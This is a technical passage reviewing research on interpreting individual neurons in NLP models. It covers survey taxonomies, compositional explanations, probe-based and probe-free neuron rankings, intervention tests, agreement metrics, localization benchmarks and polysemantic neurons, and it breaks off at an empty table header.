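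Belinkov and Glass had reviewed much of the early work about three years before the survey, without treating neuron analysis as a separate area. They discussed probes in a section on linguistic information, placed the NeuroX toolkit and a heat map of a position neuron under visualisation, and mentioned the erasing of hidden units under "other methods". Their online supplement, *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP*, sorts studies by network component, linguistic property and method, and lists neurons as a component alongside word embeddings and attention weights. They traced this kind of analysis back to about 1990, when Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences and compared the activations of their hidden units with grammatical relations such as agreement.

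In the 2021 version of their survey, Sajjad and two colleagues wrote that earlier surveys had largely ignored neurons, and cited two from 2020. The 78 references in the 2022 version don't include Belinkov and Glass's review, which is surprising because Belinkov had written several of the main neuron papers with all three of them.

### Five families of methods

The methods in the survey have three aims. Some are used to find the concept a given neuron responds to, where a concept can be anything from a single word to a grammatical category. Others are used to find the neurons that respond to a given concept. The rest group or rank neurons by how similarly they behave, without needing a concept.

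Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods into five families. These are the main weaknesses, most of which they point out themselves.

| Family | Example | Starts from | Returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Karpathy's coloured text | a neuron | a concept | Someone has to look at each neuron, and many show no visible pattern |
| Corpus-based | Kádár and colleagues' top contexts | a neuron | a concept | It finds only what the corpus contains |
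| Probing-based | Linguistic Correlation Analysis | a concept | neurons | It needs labelled data, and the probe may memorise words |
| Causation-based | Zeroing each unit of an LSTM | a concept or output class | neurons | Single ablations miss neurons that work together |
| Miscellaneous | Matching neurons across translation systems | neurons | neurons | Someone still has to work out what the neurons do |

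They also compare the methods by scope, by scalability, and by whether they need human judgement, need labelled data, or are causal, meaning that they test an effect on the model's output. A method's scope is local if it explains the model's behaviour on one input, and global if it covers a whole corpus. Of the 13 entries in their comparison, only ablation and knowledge attribution count as causal. The 2021 version had no family of causal methods and listed ablation with clustering among the "unsupervised" methods.

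One of the miscellaneous methods is meant to overcome the limits of the corpus. Poerner and colleagues (2018) generated new text that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. A neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing in a corpus search turned out to respond to racing in general. But Sajjad and colleagues warn that the generated text is often nonsensical and so hard to interpret.

### Describing a neuron with a logical formula

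Two of the corpus-based methods replace the person who reads the top contexts with an automatic procedure. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, built on a method for image networks, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had used to label hidden units with objects, textures and colours. (This is David Bau, not the Anthony Bau of the translation experiments.) The method treats a neuron as either on or off and measures its overlap with a concept, a score known as intersection over union:

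$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\text{inputs where } n \text{ is on and } C \text{ holds}}{\text{inputs where } n \text{ is on or } C \text{ holds, or both}}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 600 inputs, a concept is present in 400, and both occur in 300. At least one occurs in 700 inputs, so the score is 300/700, or 0.43. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score.

A single concept may describe a neuron badly, so Mu and Andreas allowed formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. If an extra condition excludes 50 of the inputs where the concept holds but the neuron is off, the score rises to 300/650, or 0.46. They could not try every formula, so at each step they extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results.

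They applied this to a network for natural language inference, which reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They examined the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words, and the degree of word overlap between the two sentences.

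Many neurons follow crude rules. Unit 870 responds when "man" is in the premise but not the hypothesis, and makes the model more likely to predict contradiction. Unit 39 responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis, and its best formula with five terms or fewer scores 0.465. That formula also requires the premise to contain no "hair", no adverb and no "'s". The extra conditions may be due to chance in the sample, because the search can pick any condition that raises the score on the 10,000 pairs.

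The score also depends on how often the neuron is on. Unit 473 scores 0.586, higher than unit 39, but Mu and Andreas call its function unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, conditions that most pairs presumably meet. If a neuron is on for a random 60% of pairs and a concept holds for 95%, the two coincide in 57% of pairs and at least one is present in 98%. The score is then 0.58, although the neuron has nothing to do with the concept. Comparing each score with the one expected by chance would reveal such cases.

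This makes one of their main results harder to interpret. They measured the network's accuracy on the pairs that switch each neuron on, and found lower accuracy for neurons with higher scores ($r = -0.60$). They conclude that neurons that fit a simple rule rely on spurious shortcuts. But a neuron that is on for almost every pair tends to have a high score, and the network's accuracy on those pairs is close to its overall average. If neurons that are rarely on respond mainly to easy pairs, that alone would produce a negative correlation. In an image classifier, with concepts such as objects and scenes, the correlation was positive (0.31).

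Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to write sentences that fool the network. The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" entails "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network predicted "contradiction". This shows that the network gives too much weight to "nobody", but it does not show that unit 39 is responsible, since other neurons may respond to the word too. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a broader survey, calls it unfortunate that Mu and Andreas did not test whether their explanations are faithful to the model. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating the explanations as causal proof.

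Treating a neuron as on or off also ignores how strongly it responds. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore computes the overlap separately for different ranges of activation.

In 2021, Sajjad and colleagues introduced this method as a way to select a concept for a given neuron, but in 2022 they listed it under "neuron search", which starts from a concept. The same scores can serve both purposes, with different results. Suppose neuron A scores 0.30 for "man" and 0.25 for "woman", while neuron B scores 0.10 and 0.20. Searching for the best "woman" neuron gives A, but labeling each neuron with its highest-scoring concept makes A a "man" neuron and B a "woman" neuron. So the top neuron for a concept may respond more strongly to a different concept.

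### Repeating a phrase to see which unit responds

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) wanted to label units without choosing the concepts in advance. They studied convolutional networks that translate text or classify it by topic or sentiment. These networks slide filters along the text, and the researchers treated each filter as one unit and averaged its activation over the sentence.

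For each unit, they took the ten training sentences with the highest activation and split them into every phrase, word and part of a word that a parser could identify. "John hit the balls" gives "hit the balls", "the balls", "balls", "ball", "s" and so on. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence ("the balls the balls the balls…") and fed the result to the network. The three pieces that activated the unit most became its labels.

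The repetition makes the comparison fairer. Na and colleagues had also tried blanking out each candidate and measuring how far the activation fell, but this favoured long phrases, because removing "hit the balls" also removes "hit".

One unit in a translation network got the labels "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another got "sure", "know" and "aware". To check the labels, Na and colleagues calculated

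$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

where $\mu_+$ is the unit's average activation on text with its labels, $\mu_-$ is its average on training sentences without them, and the denominator is the unit's full range over the training sentences. Average selectivity was highest for the repeated labels, lower for ordinary sentences that contained them, and lowest for random sentences. The first result is almost guaranteed because they chose the labels by their activation when repeated. The result for ordinary sentences is better evidence that the labels describe how the units normally respond.

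However, every unit gets three labels, even if it has no clear function. One of the top sentences for the "legal" unit was "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", which contains none of the unit's labels. The top sentences of another unit shared a tone rather than particular words, and the method could describe that tone only indirectly, with phrases such as "very disappointing". Sajjad and colleagues add that a unit may behave erratically on repeated phrases because such phrases are ungrammatical.

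In the last layer of a news classifier, the number of units labeled with a concept correlated strongly (0.732) with how often that concept occurred in the training data. Na and colleagues take this as a sign that networks represent frequent concepts with more units. The labeling method probably causes part of the correlation, since a frequent word appears in the top-activating sentences of more units and so has more chances to become a label.

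### What the survey concluded

Sajjad and colleagues conclude that neurons capture linguistic knowledge ranging from parts of words to syntactic dependencies. Simple properties are mostly in the lower layers and syntax is higher up. Information is spread across the network and often duplicated, but a small set of neurons is enough to predict any one concept. Concepts vary in how many neurons they need, and a neuron can respond to one concept or several.

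They note that the order of the layers agrees with representation analysis. This is weak confirmation, because much of the evidence from both neuron and representation analysis comes from similar probes on similar vectors. BERT is an exception to the pattern, since its top neurons for every task were spread over all layers. Fine-tuning can also change the pattern. Durrani and colleagues reported in 2021 that the neurons carrying linguistic knowledge shifted to lower layers when RoBERTa and XLNet were fine-tuned, but remained in the higher layers of BERT.

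The survey overstates some of the results it summarizes. It says that fastText needs two neurons for any grammatical property, while BERT needs up to 35 to do equally well. But Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had found that fastText kept improving noticeably up to about ten neurons. The survey also repeats the claim that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant, although the method behind that figure could group neurons that were only weakly correlated.

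### The gaps it admitted

Sajjad and colleagues are more critical when they list the open problems. There is no benchmark, because nobody knows the right set of neurons for a concept in a trained network. Researchers therefore tend to check a ranking of neurons with a test that resembles the method that produced it, such as judging a probe's ranking by a probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov had recently criticised this practice, and the survey repeats their advice to check a ranking with a different kind of method.

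Most methods ignore interactions between neurons because there are too many combinations to try. The elastic net penalty in Linguistic Correlation Analysis is meant to keep related neurons together, but Sajjad and colleagues concede that nobody had tested how well it does this. They suggest trying evolutionary algorithms, which search for good combinations by repeatedly varying and selecting them.

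Another problem is that researchers usually choose the concepts in advance. A model may divide language differently, and a probe for nouns can't reveal a category that linguists have no name for. Sajjad and colleagues point to newer work that clusters a model's word vectors and then has people label the clusters.

They also acknowledge that few studies test whether a model uses the neurons they find. Belinkov and Glass had made the same complaint about probing in general. This lack of testing limits the survey's own conclusions, since "neurons capture syntactic dependencies" often means only that a probe can predict the dependencies from those neurons.

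Different methods may select different neurons for the same concept. Visualisation and corpus searches tend to find neurons with narrow functions, such as responding to the suffix "-less", whereas probes find groups of neurons for broad categories such as nouns.

### Is neuron analysis a separate field?

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi were leading contributors to the literature they surveyed. Fifteen of the 78 references, including one paper listed twice, have at least one of them as an author, and many of the findings on layers, redundancy and important neurons come from their group. They had a stake in presenting this work as a field of its own, but other researchers have since made a similar distinction. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), for example, separates probing representations from "more granular" work on neurons and attention heads.

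The methods alone don't justify separating neuron analysis from representation analysis. Many neuron analysis methods, including Linguistic Correlation Analysis, rely on ordinary linear probes. Researchers who compare layers in representation analysis also study where information is.

But representation analysis can't show whether a property lies on one neuron's axis or is spread over hundreds. As in the worked example at the start, a probe on the whole vector can detect plural number equally well in either case. The difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour by clamping one neuron.

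This question makes sense only if the axes are special. Sajjad and colleagues define neurons broadly enough to include both the cells of an LSTM and the layer outputs of BERT, although the axes of the layer outputs are barely special. They do not list the choice of axes as an open problem.

Mu and Andreas gave another reason to study single neurons. Researchers disagree about how complex a probe can be before it learns the task itself, and inspecting a neuron's activations directly requires no probe. They acknowledge that this approach can't detect a concept distributed across several neurons.

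## Are the top-ranked neurons the ones the model uses? 2021 to 2023

Until 2021, researchers usually tested a ranking of neurons by giving the top few to a probe, often the same one that had produced the ranking, and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out two flaws in this test. High accuracy may come from a good probe rather than a good ranking, and a probe may be able to read a property from neurons that the model does not use.

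The main experiments used multilingual BERT and were repeated on XLM-R. The neurons were the 768 output coordinates of each of layers 2, 7 and 12. The properties were 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and case, in nine languages. Not every attribute was available in every language, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

### Swapping probes and rankings

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings. Two came from probes: the linear ranking of Dalvi and colleagues, which they simplified by sorting neurons by their average absolute weight, and the Gaussian ranking of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. They devised the third, Probeless, which needs no probe. It scores neuron $j$ by

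$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's average activation over all words with the value $z$, such as past tense. If the property has only two values, the score is in effect the difference between two averages.

Probeless is fast, but it is biased towards neurons whose activations vary widely. Suppose neuron A's average activations for singular and plural nouns differ by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and neuron B's differ by 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Probeless ranks B first because its averages are further apart. But if the activations are normally distributed, the best threshold on A classifies 99.4% of nouns correctly, and the best threshold on B only 69.1%.

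Antverg and Belinkov tested seven rankings: the three rankings, their reversed versions and a random order. They gave each one to both the linear and the Gaussian probe, with up to 150 neurons at a time. Swapping rankings between probes matters because one probe can score higher than another even if its ranking is no better. Suppose one probe scores 90% on its own top ten neurons and 85% on ten random ones, while another scores 80% and 60%. The gap between 90% and 80% may then have little to do with the rankings.

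In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. The other combinations showed one of two patterns. In some, the Gaussian probe did better on random neurons, or even on neurons from the bottom of a ranking, than the linear probe did on its own top neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe's score dropped sharply as it received more neurons, sometimes below the score from always guessing the most common value. The linear probe then did better on random or bottom-ranked neurons than the Gaussian probe did on its own top neurons. One example was Russian animacy, a grammatical distinction between living and non-living things, in XLM-R.

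One ranking would have won the usual test in all of these cases, although the probes determined the result. When Stańczak and colleagues compared probes, they avoided this problem in another way, by giving each probe the same 100 random subsets of neurons at each of five sizes.

### Memorising words

Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this by measuring selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every combination, regardless of the ranking used.

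The Gaussian probe can memorise much more than a linear probe. With 150 neurons, it estimates 150 averages and 11,325 variances and covariances for each value of the property, while a linear probe learns 151 numbers per value. Memorising also helps with part-of-speech tagging, because many of the words belong to small, fixed classes such as pronouns and determiners. In most of the part-of-speech combinations, the Gaussian probe won with bad rankings.

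Comparing the rankings requires keeping the probe fixed. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of neurons, but worse on larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the greedy Gaussian search finds a few very informative neurons but then misses good combinations, as well as neurons whose activations are not normally distributed. The linear ranking's weakness on small sets makes sense because the probe learns its weights with all 768 neurons present, so a neuron's weight depends on what the others already provide.

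The choice of ranking also affects how many neurons languages appear to share. In layer 7, 70 of the top 100 Probeless neurons for number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian rankings hardly overlapped between languages. Some of the Probeless overlap may come from neurons with a wide range of activations, which can rank high for any property. In XLM-R, the Probeless lists overlapped at least as much as expected by chance for every pair of language-attribute combinations, even those with different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov took this as a sign that some neurons encode several attributes.

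### Shifting neurons towards another value

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in one layer, let the remaining layers run, and looked at the word the model predicted. They first tried zeroing the neurons. They also tried what they called translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point. To change a word from value $z$ to value $z'$, they moved each selected neuron by

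$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ falls from $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. The experiments use $\beta = 8$, a compromise chosen after trying values from 1 to 12. Larger values changed more words in the intended way but also caused more unrelated errors.

Damage to any part of a network can produce errors, so a changed prediction alone does not show that the neurons carry tense. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted a success only if the predicted word had the same lemma (dictionary form) as the original but a different value of the property. When they shifted tense, a change from "makes" to "made" was a success. A change to "make" was not, because it is still in the present tense, and neither was a change to "prepared", which is a different verb. They called the share of successes CLWV, for "correct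 lemma, wrong value". They needed software to analyse the predicted words, so they ran this test only in English, Spanish and French.

Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions were successes. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced errors in 1% of cases and no successes.

In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if". Once they zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, it mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. In some combinations, zeroing the bottom-ranked neurons worked better than zeroing the top-ranked ones.

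The next table gives the success rates for shifting neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of shifted neurons is in brackets.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
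| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

Across all three layers, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases, and the Gaussian ranking never did. Probeless had been the weakest in the probing tests, so Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same.

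They also tested models trained on a single language, where interventions generally succeeded more often and required fewer neurons. In layer 2 of the French model CamemBERT, shifting ten neurons successfully changed grammatical number about half the time, whichever of the three rankings was used to choose them.

### Does the shifting test favour Probeless?

The case for Probeless is weaker than it looks, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. For a property with two values, no other ranking moves the vector as far with the same number of neurons. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 8 moves neuron B by 8 but neuron A by only 0.8, even if the model relies on A. The test therefore favours Probeless, much as a probe's accuracy favours that probe's own ranking. Antverg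 and Belinkov did not compare rankings after shifts of equal total size, which would have helped to show whether Probeless finds neurons the model uses or just moves the vector further.

This advantage doesn't always decide the result. In XLM-R, Probeless had the highest success rate in 11 of the 24 cases, the linear ranking in eight, and they tied in five. For English tense in layer 7, the linear ranking reached 34% and Probeless only 9%.

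The numbers show that the model's output depends on the selected neurons, and that for some properties the dependence is fairly specific. They are weaker evidence that Probeless is better at finding such neurons. Later researchers have adopted it anyway. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses it to find the top neurons for a concept because it is much faster than training probes and avoids their limitations.

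### What this means for earlier ablation results

The Spanish gender result shows that neurons can matter to the output even if zeroing them does almost nothing. Suppose a model chooses a word's gender by adding up the values of 100 neurons, each of which is +1 for masculine and −1 for feminine. For a masculine word the total is 100. Zeroing half of the neurons leaves 50, so the word stays masculine. Moving a neuron by eight times the difference between its two values takes it from +1 to −15. Doing this to only seven neurons brings the total to −12, so the word becomes feminine.

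The example shows a weakness in both kinds of test. Zeroing underestimates the importance of neurons that share a function with many others, as earlier work on single ablations had suggested. But a large shift can make seven neurons outweigh the other 93, so a successful shift doesn't show that the model normally relies mainly on those seven. Bau and colleagues' translation experiments have the same limitation, since they often moved a tense neuron's activation beyond its average for the target tense.

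Earlier findings that ablation did little harm are therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. This applies to the bottom-ranked neurons in the translation systems and to the hundreds of LSTM units that Lakretz and colleagues zeroed without much effect. Their positive results for units 776 and 988 are more reliable because the test compared two forms of the same verb, "greet" and "greets". That gave it the kind of specificity that CLWV provides, whereas a drop in BLEU shows only that the translation got worse.

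The task may also partly explain the robustness to zeroing. Antverg and Belinkov did not mask any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word in its input. Predicting a hidden word might depend on more of the neurons. Other parts of a transformer can also compensate for zeroed neurons. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) reports that a model could still recover its original prediction when all but one neuron in a feed-forward layer were suppressed, and attributes this to the attention layers.

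### Scoring methods by agreement

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared rankings without a probe or a known answer by treating each ranking method's selections as votes. They reasoned that neurons are more likely to be informative if methods that work differently all select them.

They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging and chunking. Three rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe trained with an L1 penalty (Lasso), an L2 penalty (Ridge) or both (Linguistic Correlation Analysis). The other three are the Gaussian ranking, Probeless, and the overlap score (IoU) that Mu and Andreas had used to describe neurons.

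The first of their two measures, AvgOverlap, takes the top $s$ neurons from each method and computes

$$\text{AvgOverlap}(m) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m}\frac{|S_m \cap S_{m'}|}{|S_m \cup S_{m'}|}$$

where $S_m$ is the set that method $m$ selects and $M$ is the number of methods. The fraction is intersection over union again, applied here to two lists of neurons. The second measure, NeuronVote, takes the order into account. Each method gives more points to the neurons it ranks higher, the points add up to a consensus list, and a method's score is its overlap with that list.

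These scores are for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on the top 30 neurons, averaged over all layers, where Fan and colleagues report it.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 92% |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | 0.258 | 0.514 | – |
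| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 93% |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 91% |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 95% |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 | 81% |

The last column supports Antverg and Belinkov's first criticism. A probe scored 81% on 30 random neurons and 92% on 100, so accuracy is a poor measure of a ranking once the set is large. The methods based on linear probes also did best when evaluated with a linear probe.

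Probeless agreed most with the other methods in nearly all layers and models. In BERT's last layer, its NeuronVote score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515, while the score for Linguistic Correlation Analysis fell from 0.544 to 0.391. Fan and colleagues call Probeless the most reliable method. They also report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for the closest pairs. Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared up to 66% with Probeless and 64% with Lasso, whereas Ridge shared at most 29% with any method.

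### Why agreement is not correctness

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote a better one. Three of the six methods in their vote were linear probes that differed only in the penalty, and one of these, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, becomes another, Lasso, if its L2 penalty is zero.

They regard the agreement between Probeless and Lasso as more meaningful because the methods look so different. But there is a mathematical link between them. Fan and colleagues trained their probes on equal numbers of words with and without the concept. In that case, if all the weights start at zero, the slope of the average classification loss with respect to the weight of neuron $j$ is

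$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-})$$

where $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\mu_j^{-}$ are the neuron's average activations on words with and without the concept. Under a very strong L1 penalty, every weight stays at zero. As the penalty weakens, the first neuron to get a weight is the one with the steepest slope, which is the neuron that Probeless ranks first. With weaker penalties the lists can diverge, but some agreement is built in, and it includes the same preference for neurons with a wide range.

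MeanSelect, a variant that Fan and colleagues tried as a case study, fits this explanation. It divides the difference between the averages by the neuron's range, which should reduce that preference. It scored lower than Probeless on NeuronVote, with 0.476 against 0.550 in layer 6 of BERT and 0.253 against 0.497 in the last layer of XLM-R. If agreement measured correctness, these scores would mean that correcting for range made the ranking worse, which is possible but hard to believe without other evidence.

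The Gaussian ranking gives a clearer reason for caution. It came last among the six methods when Fan and colleagues compared the top 10 to 50 neurons, yet Antverg and Belinkov had found that a linear probe performed better with small sets from this ranking than with neurons selected by the probe itself. A greedy search can be expected to produce a different ranking from the other methods because it skips neurons that repeat what it has already selected, while Probeless scores each neuron separately and can select ten near-copies. If a network has several copies of the same information, two methods can also select different copies and both be right.

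A recent case shows how much this matters for claims about specific neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand feed-forward neurons are enough to detect when a language model is hallucinating, or giving a false answer as if it were true. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. A probe with an L1 penalty selected between four and ten neurons on each of three sets of questions, and these neurons predicted hallucination.

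With an L2 penalty instead, at most a quarter of the same neurons ranked at the top, and on one set of questions none did. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The selection also changed when Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data. They conclude that the selected neurons are predictive but not uniquely responsible.

Zeroing nine of the neurons also had a small effect on the model's output. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. The effect is statistically significant, but zeroing random neurons caused a drop more than half as large. The drop is also surprising, because removing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate.

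### Benchmarks with a known answer

The most direct way to test a ranking is to put information into chosen neurons and see whether the method finds them. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this with sentences the models had not seen in training, about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured what share of the chosen neurons each method recovered.

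They compared five methods. Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they respond, Zero-Out ablates them one at a time, and IG is the attribution method that Dai and colleagues used to find "knowledge neurons". Slimming and Hard Concrete come from work on making networks smaller. Both learn a mask over all the neurons at once, switching off as many as possible while keeping the sentence memorized.

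All five methods did far better than chance, and the two masking methods did best. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and Hard Concrete could select 0.5%, it recovered more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of four models. But this test counts every trained neuron as equally correct, even if some barely changed. Information that a model learns in ordinary training may also be harder to find than information forced into a small set of neurons.

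For this reason, Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had memorised in their original training. The right neurons are unknown here, so they zeroed the 0.5% that each method selected. They measured the drop in correctly reproduced tokens for the target passage and other memorised passages. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percentage points.

| Method | Drop on the target passage | Drop on other passages |
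|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| IG | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two tests ranked the methods in broadly the same order, which makes the results with injected sentences more credible. Zero-Out came only third, although it selects neurons by their individual effects under the same kind of ablation that the test uses. The effects of ablating single neurons evidently don't predict the effect of ablating many at once. Chang and colleagues think the masking methods do better because they consider neurons jointly.

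None of the methods isolated the neurons for a single passage. Zeroing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The method may have failed, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. Spreading the zeroed neurons over all layers erased more of the target passage than zeroing the same number in almost any single layer, so the memory of a passage seems to extend over many layers.

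These experiments concern memorised text, and nobody has built an equivalent test for the grammatical properties that most neuron rankings address. The closest later work deals with circuits, the connected sets of components that carry out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to contain a known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit-finding method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it.

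*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists these scores next to results for ordinary models. One method, edge attribution patching, estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried a different value. On the known circuit, it did better when the replacements were average values, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73 for values from an altered prompt. In GPT-2, where the right circuit is unknown, the benchmark measures how far the selected circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. There, values from an altered prompt did better, scoring 0.03 compared with 0.29 for average values. But the GPT-2 test also replaces everything outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt, so it resembles the version of the method that did better on it.

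## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, 2019 to 2023

Some neurons in earlier studies responded to more than their labels described. The negation neuron in a translation encoder also responded to "appeal", and the search for knowledge neurons in LLaMA-2 picked out the same neuron for singular nouns, masculine pronouns and plural verbs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. By 2023, they had a theory that predicts polysemantic neurons, which had at first looked like exceptions, and evidence that such neurons are common in the early layers of language models.

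### Fifty neurons and nine labels

Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, trained a small LSTM to find names in text by giving each word one of nine labels. Each of the four kinds of name (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous) had one label for the first word and another for any later words, and the ninth label was for words outside names. In "Bank of England", "Bank" gets the label for the first word of an organisation's name, and "of" and "England" get the label for later words.

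The network had one layer of 50 neurons, followed by a linear layer that gave every label a score. Neuron $i$ contributes $W_{ij}h_i$ to the score of label $j$, where $h_i$ is its activation and $W_{ij}$ is a weight. Xin and colleagues defined the neuron's sensitivity to the label as

$$s_{ij} = \text{mean}(W_{ij}h_i \mid \text{label } j \text{ predicted}) - \text{mean}(W_{ij}h_i \mid \text{another label predicted})$$

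Neuron 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 to the first words of miscellaneous names and at most 0.18 to any other label. Neuron 17 was sensitive to two labels, with a sensitivity of 1.17 to the first words of locations and 1.29 to the later words of miscellaneous names. Neuron 7 had a sensitivity of at most 0.10 to any label.

They then zeroed neurons cumulatively, starting with those most sensitive to a given label. Accuracy fell fastest on that label, unsurprisingly, since those neurons had added the most to its score. But neuron 38 ranked seventh for the first words of locations and fourth for the later words of organisations, and when they zeroed it as part of the location ranking, accuracy fell on both labels.

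This doesn't show that neuron 38 does two unrelated things, because a neuron that responded only to place names would help with both labels. "England" is a place name even when it is part of "Bank of England". Xin and colleagues found the same correlations between labels in four networks trained from different random starting points. They similarly speculated that the neurons track coarser information, such as the broad type of a word and whether a name has already begun.

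Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) later drew this distinction explicitly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They call a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons "faceted", and one that responds to dice and poetry polysemantic, but they admit that the boundary is subjective. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. Few reports of polysemantic neurons test the causal condition.

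The survey by Sajjad and colleagues cites Xin and colleagues as evidence that some neurons are "polysemous", and gives such neurons as one reason visualisation can fail. Under the same heading, it lists Bau and colleagues' tense neuron, which tracks one property with two values, so the survey does not use the term only for neurons that respond to unrelated things.

### One BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

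Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful neurons in BERT and at first seemed to find them. They studied the last layer's output at a special token that BERT places before every text, whose vector is often used to summarize the sentence. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most.

The top sentences for neuron 221 among 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would probably have concluded that the neuron responds only to the pattern found in that dataset.

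To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many lists of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Some lists contained the top sentences for a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of all 768 neurons.

| Sentences in the list | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
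|---|---|---|---|
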